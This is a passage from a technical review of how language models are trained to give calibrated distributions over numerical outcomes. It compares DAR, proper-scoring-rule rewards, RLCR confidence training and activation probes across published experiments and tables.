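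If the errors followed a bell curve and every DAR interval were too narrow by the ratio in the table, a nominal 90% interval would contain about 37% of outcomes on ESOL, 17% on FreeSolv and 21% on Lipo. These are rough estimates because they come from averages rather than measured coverage. The limited number of rollouts can't fully explain the gap, since the bias at K = 12 would make an ideal bell curve only a fifth too narrow. Memorised training labels and GRPO's division by the standard deviation could both narrow the samples further, but the experiments don't separate these causes.

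The mismatch is even larger on APPS, where DAR's samples had an average standard deviation of about 300 bytes but its typical errors were about 30,000 bytes. The average may reflect a small number of programs with very large errors, but a scheduler that reserved memory according to the raw spread would often reserve too little.

The samples drawn during training also suggest that DAR prevented only part of the collapse and left the spread too narrow. Park and colleagues tracked the bracketing rate, which is the share of inputs for which the target lies within the range of the sampled answers, endpoints included. It was 53.6% under DAR and 37.7% under the squared-error reward. They interpret the difference as useful variety. But for continuous outcomes, the range of 12 samples from a calibrated model would contain the outcome 84.6% of the time. Even the too-narrow distribution that DAR's objective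 favours at K = 12 would bracket the outcome 77% of the time.

### Coverage after recalibration

Park and colleagues rescaled each method's spreads before measuring coverage. The coverage of the 90% intervals was then off by an average of about 3 percentage points for DAR, 15 for supervised fine-tuning and 42 for the squared-error reward.

The error of 0.42 means the squared-error model's intervals contained only about half of the outcomes, which is expected after a collapse that rescaling can't undo. Supervised fine-tuning's error of 0.15 is also too large to come from intervals that contained too many outcomes, so its intervals missed too many on at least some of the data.

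DAR's 0.03 is about as low as one could hope for with only 65 test molecules, because chance alone would make a perfectly calibrated model's coverage differ from 90% by about 3 points on average.

One factor was therefore enough to correct the overall width of DAR's intervals, but not the other methods'. A plot of spread against error for individual predictions from all five datasets, both on a logarithmic scale, gives better evidence on whether the spread varies correctly from input to input. DAR had the strongest correlation between spread and error of the three methods.

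The coverage and the correlation are reasonable evidence that DAR's spreads are useful when labelled data is available for recalibration. Park and colleagues don't report coverage before rescaling.

The paper calls the supervised fine-tuned model's uncertainty in the same plot "overly diffuse". The ratios above show the opposite for molecules, where the spread of the model's samples was several times smaller than its errors. Both findings can be true if the model spreads its answers too widely on easy inputs and far too little on hard ones.

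### The CRPS results

The CRPS scores the raw samples, so recalibration doesn't affect it. Park and colleagues normalise it within each dataset, and lower values are better.

| Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBSS | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.339 |
| APPS | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| ESOL | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.279 |
| FreeSolv | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.420 |
| Lipo | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.498 |

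DAR has the best score on four datasets. The weighted interval score ranks the three methods in the same order on every dataset. DAR's advantage over supervised fine-tuning ranges from about 9% on ESOL and FreeSolv to between 1% and 2% on APPS and Lipo.

The results on ESOL are the clearest sign that DAR improved the predicted distribution. DAR's RMSE there was only 1% lower than supervised fine-tuning's, so greater accuracy probably explains little of the 9% improvement in CRPS. DAR's wider spread is a more likely cause, because all the models' predictions were too narrowly spread. On Lipo, RMSE fell by 5% but CRPS by less than 2%, which suggests that a narrower spread offset part of the benefit of greater accuracy.

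On APPS, the CRPS is almost no help in judging the models' uncertainty. Every model's spread was tiny compared with its errors, so the spread term was close to zero and the CRPS was nearly the same as the average absolute error. As a result, the collapsed squared-error model scored only 2% worse than DAR.

On KBSS, supervised fine-tuning does about 10% better than DAR, even though DAR ranks the programs better. Park and colleagues attribute this to a small number of programs with very large errors, where DAR's narrower distribution hurts its results. When they exclude the worst 2% of cases, DAR does slightly better than supervised fine-tuning.

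That explains where DAR loses but doesn't remove the objection. The excluded cases are the ones in which a narrow distribution does the most harm, and a proper scoring rule protects against overconfidence only if they are included in the score. If outcomes follow a bell curve and the most extreme 2% are dropped, the best-scoring bell curve is about 4% narrower than the true one. An engineer would also need a wider spread on hard programs to notice that a prediction could be badly wrong. KBSS is better understood as a case where DAR improved the ranking and made the distribution worse.

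### Which part of the method helps?

Park and colleagues compared DAR with eight other objectives. The code columns again give rank correlation (higher is better), and the molecular columns give RMSE (lower is better).

| Objective | KBSS | APPS | ESOL | FreeSolv | Lipo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.878 | 2.561 | 0.822 |
| Squared error + variance bonus | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.881 | 2.388 | 0.807 |
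| Squared error + entropy bonus | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.885 | 2.424 | 0.828 |
| Gaussian likelihood | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.877 | 3.389 | 0.910 |
| Gaussian CRPS | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.883 | 2.866 | 0.907 |
| Pinball loss | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.890 | 2.972 | 0.920 |
| CRPS with group mean | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.875 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Likelihood with leave-one-out | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.880 | 2.368 | 0.797 |
| DAR | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.871 | 2.360 | 0.776 |

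DAR has the best result in every column, but some simpler methods come close. On FreeSolv, rewarding variance as well as accuracy achieves 86% of DAR's improvement over squared error. This makes sense because a squared-error reward penalises the variance of the answers, and the bonus offsets that penalty. The same bonus has no effect on KBSS. An entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable tokens, lowers the KBSS correlation from 0.60 to 0.52. This bonus ignores the numerical distance between answers, so it can favour answers that are different and wrong.

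The two variants that each change one component of DAR come even closer to its results. One scores the set by a likelihood instead of the CRPS, and the other replaces leave-one-out credit with a group mean. On FreeSolv, both are within 0.6% of DAR. The largest gap is on KBSS, where they score 0.63 and 0.62 against DAR's 0.66.

The group-mean variant's results are hard to interpret. If every rollout received the CRPS of its set and GRPO then subtracted the group mean, all advantages would be zero, as Arabi and colleagues prove for any shared reward. But the variant beat both supervised fine-tuning and the squared-error reward on all five datasets, so it must have had some other learning signal, perhaps from comparing different inputs. The paper doesn't explain what that signal was, so we can't tell from this result how much leave-one-out credit improves on a well-defined alternative.

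The Gaussian and pinball baselines differ from DAR in architecture as well as loss. They use value heads, which Park and colleagues describe as trained on a frozen language model, whereas DAR updates the language model itself. A frozen model can't learn to represent the program features that affect memory use, which could explain why these baselines do badly on APPS, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.78.

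A fairer comparison is with the ordinary value head, which was trained with squared error on the same kind of frozen model. Its errors were 3.460 on FreeSolv, 0.946 on Lipo and 0.893 on ESOL. All three distributional losses gave lower errors on all three datasets, so training on the distribution seems to improve accuracy when the architecture is roughly the same. The comparison doesn't show that sampled answers work better than a value head. Testing that would require fine-tuning the whole model with each of these losses.

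The baselines don't include a reward equal to minus the absolute error. DAR's centred reward is that same quantity plus the distance from the other answers, so this control would isolate the effect of the spread term. The squared-error baseline removes the spread term but also changes the error term, and a single extreme answer dominates a group's squared errors much more than its absolute errors. Some of DAR's advantage could come from this difference.

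The ablations also measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether a variance bonus would produce equally good intervals or which component of DAR improves the spread. Testing a version without GRPO's division by the standard deviation would be especially informative, because Ye and colleagues found that forecasts became overconfident with the division even when accuracy hardly changed.

### Number of rollouts and temperature

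| Rollouts per input | KBSS, rank correlation | Synthetic task, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 1.49 |
| 24 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

With only four rollouts (K = 4), DAR's correlation on KBSS is slightly below that of supervised fine-tuning. Increasing K to 8 gives most of the benefit of more rollouts, and going from 12 to 24 doesn't improve the ranking.

The error on the synthetic task rises between 8 and 12 rollouts and falls again at 24. The theory doesn't predict this pattern, so it probably reflects variation between training runs. If so, differences of about 0.1 on this task are too small to interpret.

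These results fit the prediction that small groups distort the objective, but they don't test it. Accuracy can level off long before the width is right, so a test would need the raw coverage at each K.

Temperature made less difference. On KBSS, the correlation was 0.62 at a temperature of 0.7, 0.66 at 1.0 and 0.65 at 1.3. On the synthetic task, the error at those temperatures was 1.55, 1.49 and 1.48. Lower temperatures make the answers more alike, so the reward is based on fewer differences between them.

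### Written reasoning

In the main experiments, the model gives its number directly. Park and colleagues also used ESOL to test whether writing out reasoning first helps.

| Model | Told to reason first? | Average tokens | Rank correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | no | 1,072 | 0.67 | 1.62 |
| Before training | yes | 2,737 | 0.66 | 1.68 |
| After DAR | no | 7 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
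| After DAR | yes | 2,584 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

Reasoning made the trained model less accurate and required about 370 times as many tokens. The comparison before training is harder to interpret because the model wrote over 1,000 tokens even when not asked to reason. Park and colleagues limit their conclusion to a small model trained and tested on a single task, and say that reasoning may still help in broader training.

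They suggest that reinforcement learning on written reasoning reduces the variety of the answers, citing a total variance of 3.5 with reasoning and 4.2 without. These values are too large to be the variance of repeated answers for one molecule. In the main ESOL results, the standard deviation for a single molecule was 0.255, a variance of about 0.07. The total variance must therefore come mostly from differences between molecules, so it's weak evidence about the variety of answers for a single molecule.

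The table also conflicts with the main results. DAR without reasoning has an error of 0.73 here and 0.871 in the main comparison, although the model and dataset have the same names. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the reasoning test may have used other test molecules or another training run. The untrained model also had a lower error here without examples (1.62) than in the main comparison with 50 examples (2.133). An easier test set might explain that, as might the longer answers.

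Whatever the cause, the two figures differ by 0.14, which is 14 times the difference between DAR and supervised fine-tuning on ESOL. The claim that DAR is the most accurate method on this dataset is therefore weak. The comparison of answers with and without reasoning is less affected, provided both came from the same set-up.

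## Should a model sample its distribution or state it?

Instead of sampling many single numbers, a language model can state a whole forecast in one answer. The forecast may be a probability for an event, a probability for each of several bins, or a list of quantiles. A proper scoring rule can then reward that answer independently of the other rollouts. For the target that is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, a rollout that states these probabilities has a CRPS (lower is better) of 0.9 if the outcome is 0 and 4.9 if it is 10, or 2.1 on average. A rollout that states an even split scores 2.5 either way.

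Each stated forecast is rewarded on its own, so there is no score for the whole set to divide among the rollouts. Training still drives the model toward a single output, which would destroy the spread if the outputs were sampled numbers. This does no harm to stated forecasts because the output with the highest expected reward is the true distribution, and a model that writes it every time still expresses the right uncertainty. Subtracting the group mean doesn't narrow the optimum, since each reward depends on only one rollout.

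Two of DAR's problems remain. Dividing by the standard deviation favours overconfident forecasts, and a model can memorise the training outcomes and state each one with certainty.

### Cost, shape and disagreement

Which approach takes less compute depends mainly on whether the model reasons in writing. On ESOL, 32 samples from the model that Park and colleagues trained take about 220 tokens without reasoning and about 83,000 with it. A model that states its distribution has to reason only once.

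Samples can follow a distribution of any shape, but a small set shows that shape only roughly. For example, an outcome with a probability of 1% appears in about 28% of sets of 32 samples. A stated forecast can include the 1% directly, but its format limits which shapes it can express. A mean and a standard deviation can't describe two peaks, and bins don't show how probability is distributed within each bin.

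The two approaches also treat disagreement between rollouts differently. Suppose half of the rollouts conclude that a program takes about 60 milliseconds and the other half about 80. If each rollout gives one number, the spread of those numbers represents the uncertainty. If each rollout instead states a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of 11.2, but a user who reads only one rollout sees 5. Training should reduce disagreement between the stated curves, because all rollouts start from the same input and so share the same best forecast. Until it does, a single stated forecast can be too narrow even if it fits the reasoning in its own rollout.

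### Forecasts over bins

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, used stated forecasts to decide which GPU programs are worth timing. Automated searches for faster GPU code propose thousands of candidates, and compiling, checking and timing each one takes between 20 seconds and two and a half minutes on average, depending on the programming language. The model reads a reference program and a candidate, reasons briefly, and gives a probability for each of eight bins of relative speed. The top bin covers all speedups above fourfold, so a forecast can't distinguish a fivefold speedup from a twentyfold one.

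The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B with three different rewards. The first is 1 if the most likely bin is correct and 0 if not. The other two add 1 minus a proper score to it:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{b=1}^{8}\big(p_b - \mathbf{1}\{b=y\}\big)^2, \qquad \mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7}\big(F_k - \mathbf{1}\{y\le k\}\big)^2.$$

Here p_b is the stated probability of bin b, F_k is the total stated probability of bins 1 to k, and y is the measured bin. With either score, adding the correctness reward doesn't change which distribution the model should state, because the most likely bin under the true distribution is also the best single guess.

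The table shows the changes after training, measured on 480 programs for six tasks. Calibration error compares the probability of the most likely bin with how often that bin was correct. Forecast error is the average gap between predicted and measured speedup. The last column shows the share of the best available speedup a user finds by timing only the top-ranked candidates.

| Reward | Calibration error | Forecast error | Speedup found |
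|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.441 | 0.643 | 82.9% |
| Correctness | −0.031 | +0.118 | −1.3 points |
| Correctness + CRPS | −0.025 | +0.100 | −1.1 points |
| Correctness + Brier | −0.106 | +0.130 | +2.1 points |

Only the Brier reward improved calibration much, and the model trained with it still had a large error of 0.335. All three rewards made the forecast error worse. The change in the speedup found is too small to interpret, since the untrained model's own result varied by almost 4 points between repeats.

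Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to give the better ranking, because it accounts for the order of the bins. One likely reason for its weak effect is that the correctness reward outweighs it. The correctness reward is worth 1, while a forecast that puts all its probability one bin away from the truth loses 1 under the Brier score but only 1/7 under this CRPS. The results with and without the CRPS are indeed similar. The calibration measure also favours the Brier score, because both treat a near miss as simply wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the CRPS as a reward for stated forecasts.

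Under the correctness reward, calibration error fell slightly, but the model became confident about some candidates for which its predictions were far off. Calibration error alone would also have hidden this side effect. With the Brier term, higher confidence almost always meant a smaller forecast error.

The Brier-trained model was useful in an actual search. The search proposed four times as many candidates as an ordinary search and timed only the quarter the model ranked highest. With the same number of measurements, it found faster programs on three of six tasks and an equally fast one on a fourth. The ordinary search did better on the other two, by 5% and 7%.

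Park and colleagues also predicted the speed of GPU code, but with a different model, target and measure. Comparing the two sets of results therefore can't show whether sampling the distribution or stating it works better.

### Five scoring rules with the same optimum

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of scoring rule matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether US consumer prices would rise by at least 4% over a year. The model read news summaries from before a cutoff date, reasoned, and stated a probability. Each training run used a different strictly proper score as the reward. The researchers subtracted the group mean from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation or add a KL penalty, so that the scoring rule alone determined the objective.

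The table shows the results on 965 other questions, with five forecasts for each. Lower Brier scores and calibration errors are better. The ranking column gives the chance that an event that happened got a higher probability than one that didn't.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
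| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Training with each of the rewards improved on the untrained model. Of the test events, 28.5% happened, and a forecaster who always stated 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beats that score by 9% and the Brier-trained model beats it by 19%.

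The best forecast is the same under all five rules, but the penalty for missing it differs. Forecasting 46% for an event with a probability of 50% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier penalty, as does forecasting 1% for an event with a probability of 5%. Under the logarithmic score, the second error adds about 13 times as much as the first. The Beta(8,8) score, by contrast, puts nearly all its weight on probabilities near 50%, so a forecast of 1% gets almost the same reward as one of 10%. Most events in this dataset were unlikely, which may explain why training with this score left the calibration error almost as high as before.

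The close results at the top of the table depend on chance in training. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the logarithmic reward had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066). However, one of its three runs had a calibration error of 0.063, which is within the range of the Brier runs (0.059 to 0.073). The other three rewards had one run each.

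Memorisation can't explain much here, because training ran for 200 steps of 32 questions each. That is at most 6,400 questions, less than one pass over the data. DAR's training on code made about 13 passes, so the news forecasts are a cleaner test of whether a proper score with one outcome per input teaches calibration.

Taking the median forecast from the five rollouts for each question also improved the Brier score, from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the Brier-trained model, from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the log-trained model, and from 0.1861 to 0.1788 for the untrained model. Using the mean instead would have reduced the score by the variance of the five forecasts around it. If the median gave about the same gain as the mean would have, forecasts for the same question typically differed from their mean by about 5 percentage points for the log-trained model, 6 for the Brier-trained model and 9 for the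 untrained one.

Combining forecasts did not reliably improve calibration. Using the median instead of a single forecast lowered calibration error from 0.065 to 0.060 for the Brier-trained model but raised it from 0.042 to 0.047 for the log-trained model. A statistical breakdown of the errors suggests that the Brier-trained model used more relevant information, while the log-trained model's forecasts had less random variation. The Brier reward might therefore suit users who can run several rollouts, and the logarithmic reward might suit those who act on a single forecast.

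### Confidence in a single answer

A model can also give one answer and state the probability that it is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method for training this RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

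The first term rewards accuracy and the second is minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct with an honest confidence.

Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score would break this. The expected reward for stating the honest confidence p would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 65%. On questions that hard, the model would do better by deliberately giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%, which earns a reward of zero. Bounded scores such as the Brier score avoid this problem if the correctness reward has enough weight. Turtel and colleagues could use the logarithmic score safely because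 their model doesn't choose which event to forecast.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The model trained only for correctness was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would get by always claiming certainty. The model trained with RLCR was right 62.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.03. After separate training on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.26 with correctness-only training and 0.10 with RLCR, with nearly equal accuracy.

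Calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. On six datasets that the HotpotQA models had not trained on, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained for correctness and 0.40 for the untrained model.

Written reasoning about uncertainty helped, unlike the reasoning in Park and colleagues' test on ESOL. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip analyzing what might be wrong, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its answers shortened from 249 to 113 tokens. Adding the same analysis to the model trained for correctness reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the reasoning.

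Reasoning also makes the probabilities of the answer's tokens a poor measure of confidence. The model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, and then assigns a probability near 1 to the tokens that state it. Confidence computed from those tokens had a calibration error of 0.36. Recovering the uncertainty by sampling would require repeating the reasoning, not just the final answer.

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence in an answer, not a distribution over numbers. To use it for regression, someone would first have to define what counts as correct, such as an answer within 5% of the measured value, and the confidence would then describe only that range. But stated confidence can be combined with sampling. Across seven datasets, weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence led to more accurate final answers than counting every answer equally.

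### Do stated and sampled distributions agree?

A model that states a distribution correctly doesn't necessarily sample from it. Researchers who use a model to simulate survey respondents often ask it the same question many times and treat each reply as one respondent. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models trained to follow instructions mostly repeat a single reply when used this way, and that the problem grows with each stage of this training. The same models could describe the range of replies accurately in one answer. Asking for this description instead of simulating respondents one at a time more than halved the error against real survey data.

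This matters for DAR because Park and colleagues also start from an instruction-tuned model. DAR can only strengthen variety that already appears in the samples, because every advantage is zero when all 12 rollouts give the same number.

RLCR's results include a partial check of whether a model's stated confidences are consistent. If a model gives several different answers to one question, its confidences in them shouldn't add up to more than 1. On HotpotQA, the sums for the RLCR model clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they were often higher. The check doesn't compare the stated confidences with how often the model gives each answer.

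Arabi and colleagues tested the mismatch between stating a distribution and sampling from it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They told the model that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one flip. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. Yet for five of six families of distributions, it named the family and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. Choosing the best temperature for each distribution, with knowledge of the right answer, removed only 19% of the error in its samples on families outside the training data.

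But stating the parameters is easier than stating the probabilities. When the researchers asked the model to list outcomes with their probabilities, most of its lists were unusable. The usable ones had a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was small, and the prompting method's developers report that it works better on larger models. Still, a user can't assume that a stated distribution is right just because the model seems to understand the question.

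### Training a model to sample a known distribution

The witness advantage, which rewards outcomes that appear too rarely among the other rollouts, reduced the model's probability of heads for the coin from 0.678 to 0.041. This removed most of the error, but heads was still about eight times too likely. Arabi and colleagues trained the model on 80 distributions for 600 steps, in about one hour on one GPU. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model with cross-entropy on the exact target probabilities.

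The table gives the median distance to the target, minus the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance. The first two columns leave out the Zipf family, whose distributions have many rare outcomes. MMLU tests general knowledge and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Model | Training distributions | New parameters | New families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
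| Untrained | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy training matched familiar distributions more closely but lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval. Part of that drop comes from the training recipe, which had no KL penalty, used a learning rate five times as high, and wasn't tuned to preserve other abilities. The researchers note that earlier work with a gentler recipe reported little decline.

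The gains on new families were uneven. The error fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for the logarithmic series, whose shape resembles a training family, but didn't fall for the number of empty boxes after balls land in boxes at random.

Scoring subgroups of 64 rollouts failed on the training distributions. Outside the Zipf family, the median distance to the target started and ended at 0.55. The comparison is less clear on new families, where subgroup scoring removed 25% to 31% of the error and the witness advantage, which credits each outcome separately, removed 34% to 39%. Those runs used different group sizes, and the margins of error overlap. The case for the witness advantage is therefore strong on distributions like those in training and weaker on new ones.

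On the binomial and Poisson distributions with the largest errors, the standard deviation of the model's draws was typically 7 to 15 times too large, both before and after training. This error is especially relevant to numerical prediction. The witness advantage in these experiments counts only exact matches, so it treats a draw slightly too high like one a thousand times too high. A reward that takes distance into account, as DAR does, might correct the excess spread faster.

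Supervised training can also teach sampling to larger models. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a named distribution. Their method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, has two versions. The soft version computes the correct probability of each possible next token and trains the model to match it. If 40% of the distribution's probability lies on numbers that begin with 7, the model learns to start with 7 40% of the time. The hard version draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model to write them, using ordinary cross-entropy.

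Training covered 24 families of distributions, and the tests included 12 others. The researchers measured the average distance between the sorted samples and the matching quantiles of the target, relative to the target's width. Both versions reduced this error by a median factor of two to four. They worked about equally well, but the hard version used about ten times as many updates because each draw contains less information than the full distribution.

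The training also made answers to open requests more varied. When asked repeatedly for a random city, animal or similar item, Qwen3-14B gave a different answer in 11% of attempts before training and 49% after the soft version. But training clearly lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have caused this. The soft version lowered GPT-OSS-20B's combined score on five benchmarks from 0.463 to 0.332, but raised Qwen3-14B's from 0.682 to 0.719.

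In all these sampling experiments, the researchers knew the target distribution. In regression, nobody knows it, and each input usually comes with one recorded outcome. The hard version of Calibration Fine-Tuning trains on single numbers, as ordinary regression does, but the model trained on 32 independent draws for each prompt. A regression model that passes over its data 32 times gets the same label each time. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to turn a known distribution into samples, but not that it can work out the right distribution for a new molecule or program.

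Arabi and colleagues trained a model on draws from urns and on survey answers, with the probabilities in the prompt. They then removed the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. Training still reduced the error by 56% to 69%, so the skill doesn't depend entirely on reading the probabilities from the prompt. However, the training signal came from complete distributions.

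### Reading the distribution without sampling

A user might avoid both repeated sampling and a written forecast by reading the distribution from the model's internal activations. Piskorz and colleagues did this for time series by training small networks, called probes, on the activations of Llama-2-7B. The probes use the activations of the last eight layers at the end of the input to predict seven quantiles of the model's answers. For each quantile, one network predicts the order of magnitude and another predicts the value relative to it, because otherwise the largest numbers would dominate the training. They trained the probes on answers sampled from the model, using the pinball loss.

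On artificial series with values of very different sizes, the predicted 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's samples, and the 50% intervals contained 48% to 53%. A similar probe for the mean predicted the true next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples, but the model had to process the input only once.

Probes worked less well on unfamiliar data. The researchers collected about 45,000 real series from 31 datasets. When probes were trained on part of every dataset, their 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's samples. That share fell to 82.1% on datasets left out of training, and to 67.7% for probes trained only on artificial series. Differences in scale are one likely cause, since the model's answers ranged from thousandths to trillions.

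The method also requires a lot of computation up front. The largest artificial collection had about 66,000 series with 100 samples each, or about 6.6 million samples, enough to draw 32 samples for each of about 206,000 inputs. Each language model needs its own probe, and the user needs access to the model's activations. Companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide that access.

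These coverage figures measure how well the probe reproduces the model's own distribution, not how often the interval contains the true outcome. If a model's samples are several times too narrow, as DAR's seem to be, an accurate probe will give equally narrow intervals. The probe also reads the activations before the model starts to answer, so it may work less well for a model that reasons first, because the final number depends on steps the model has not yet written.
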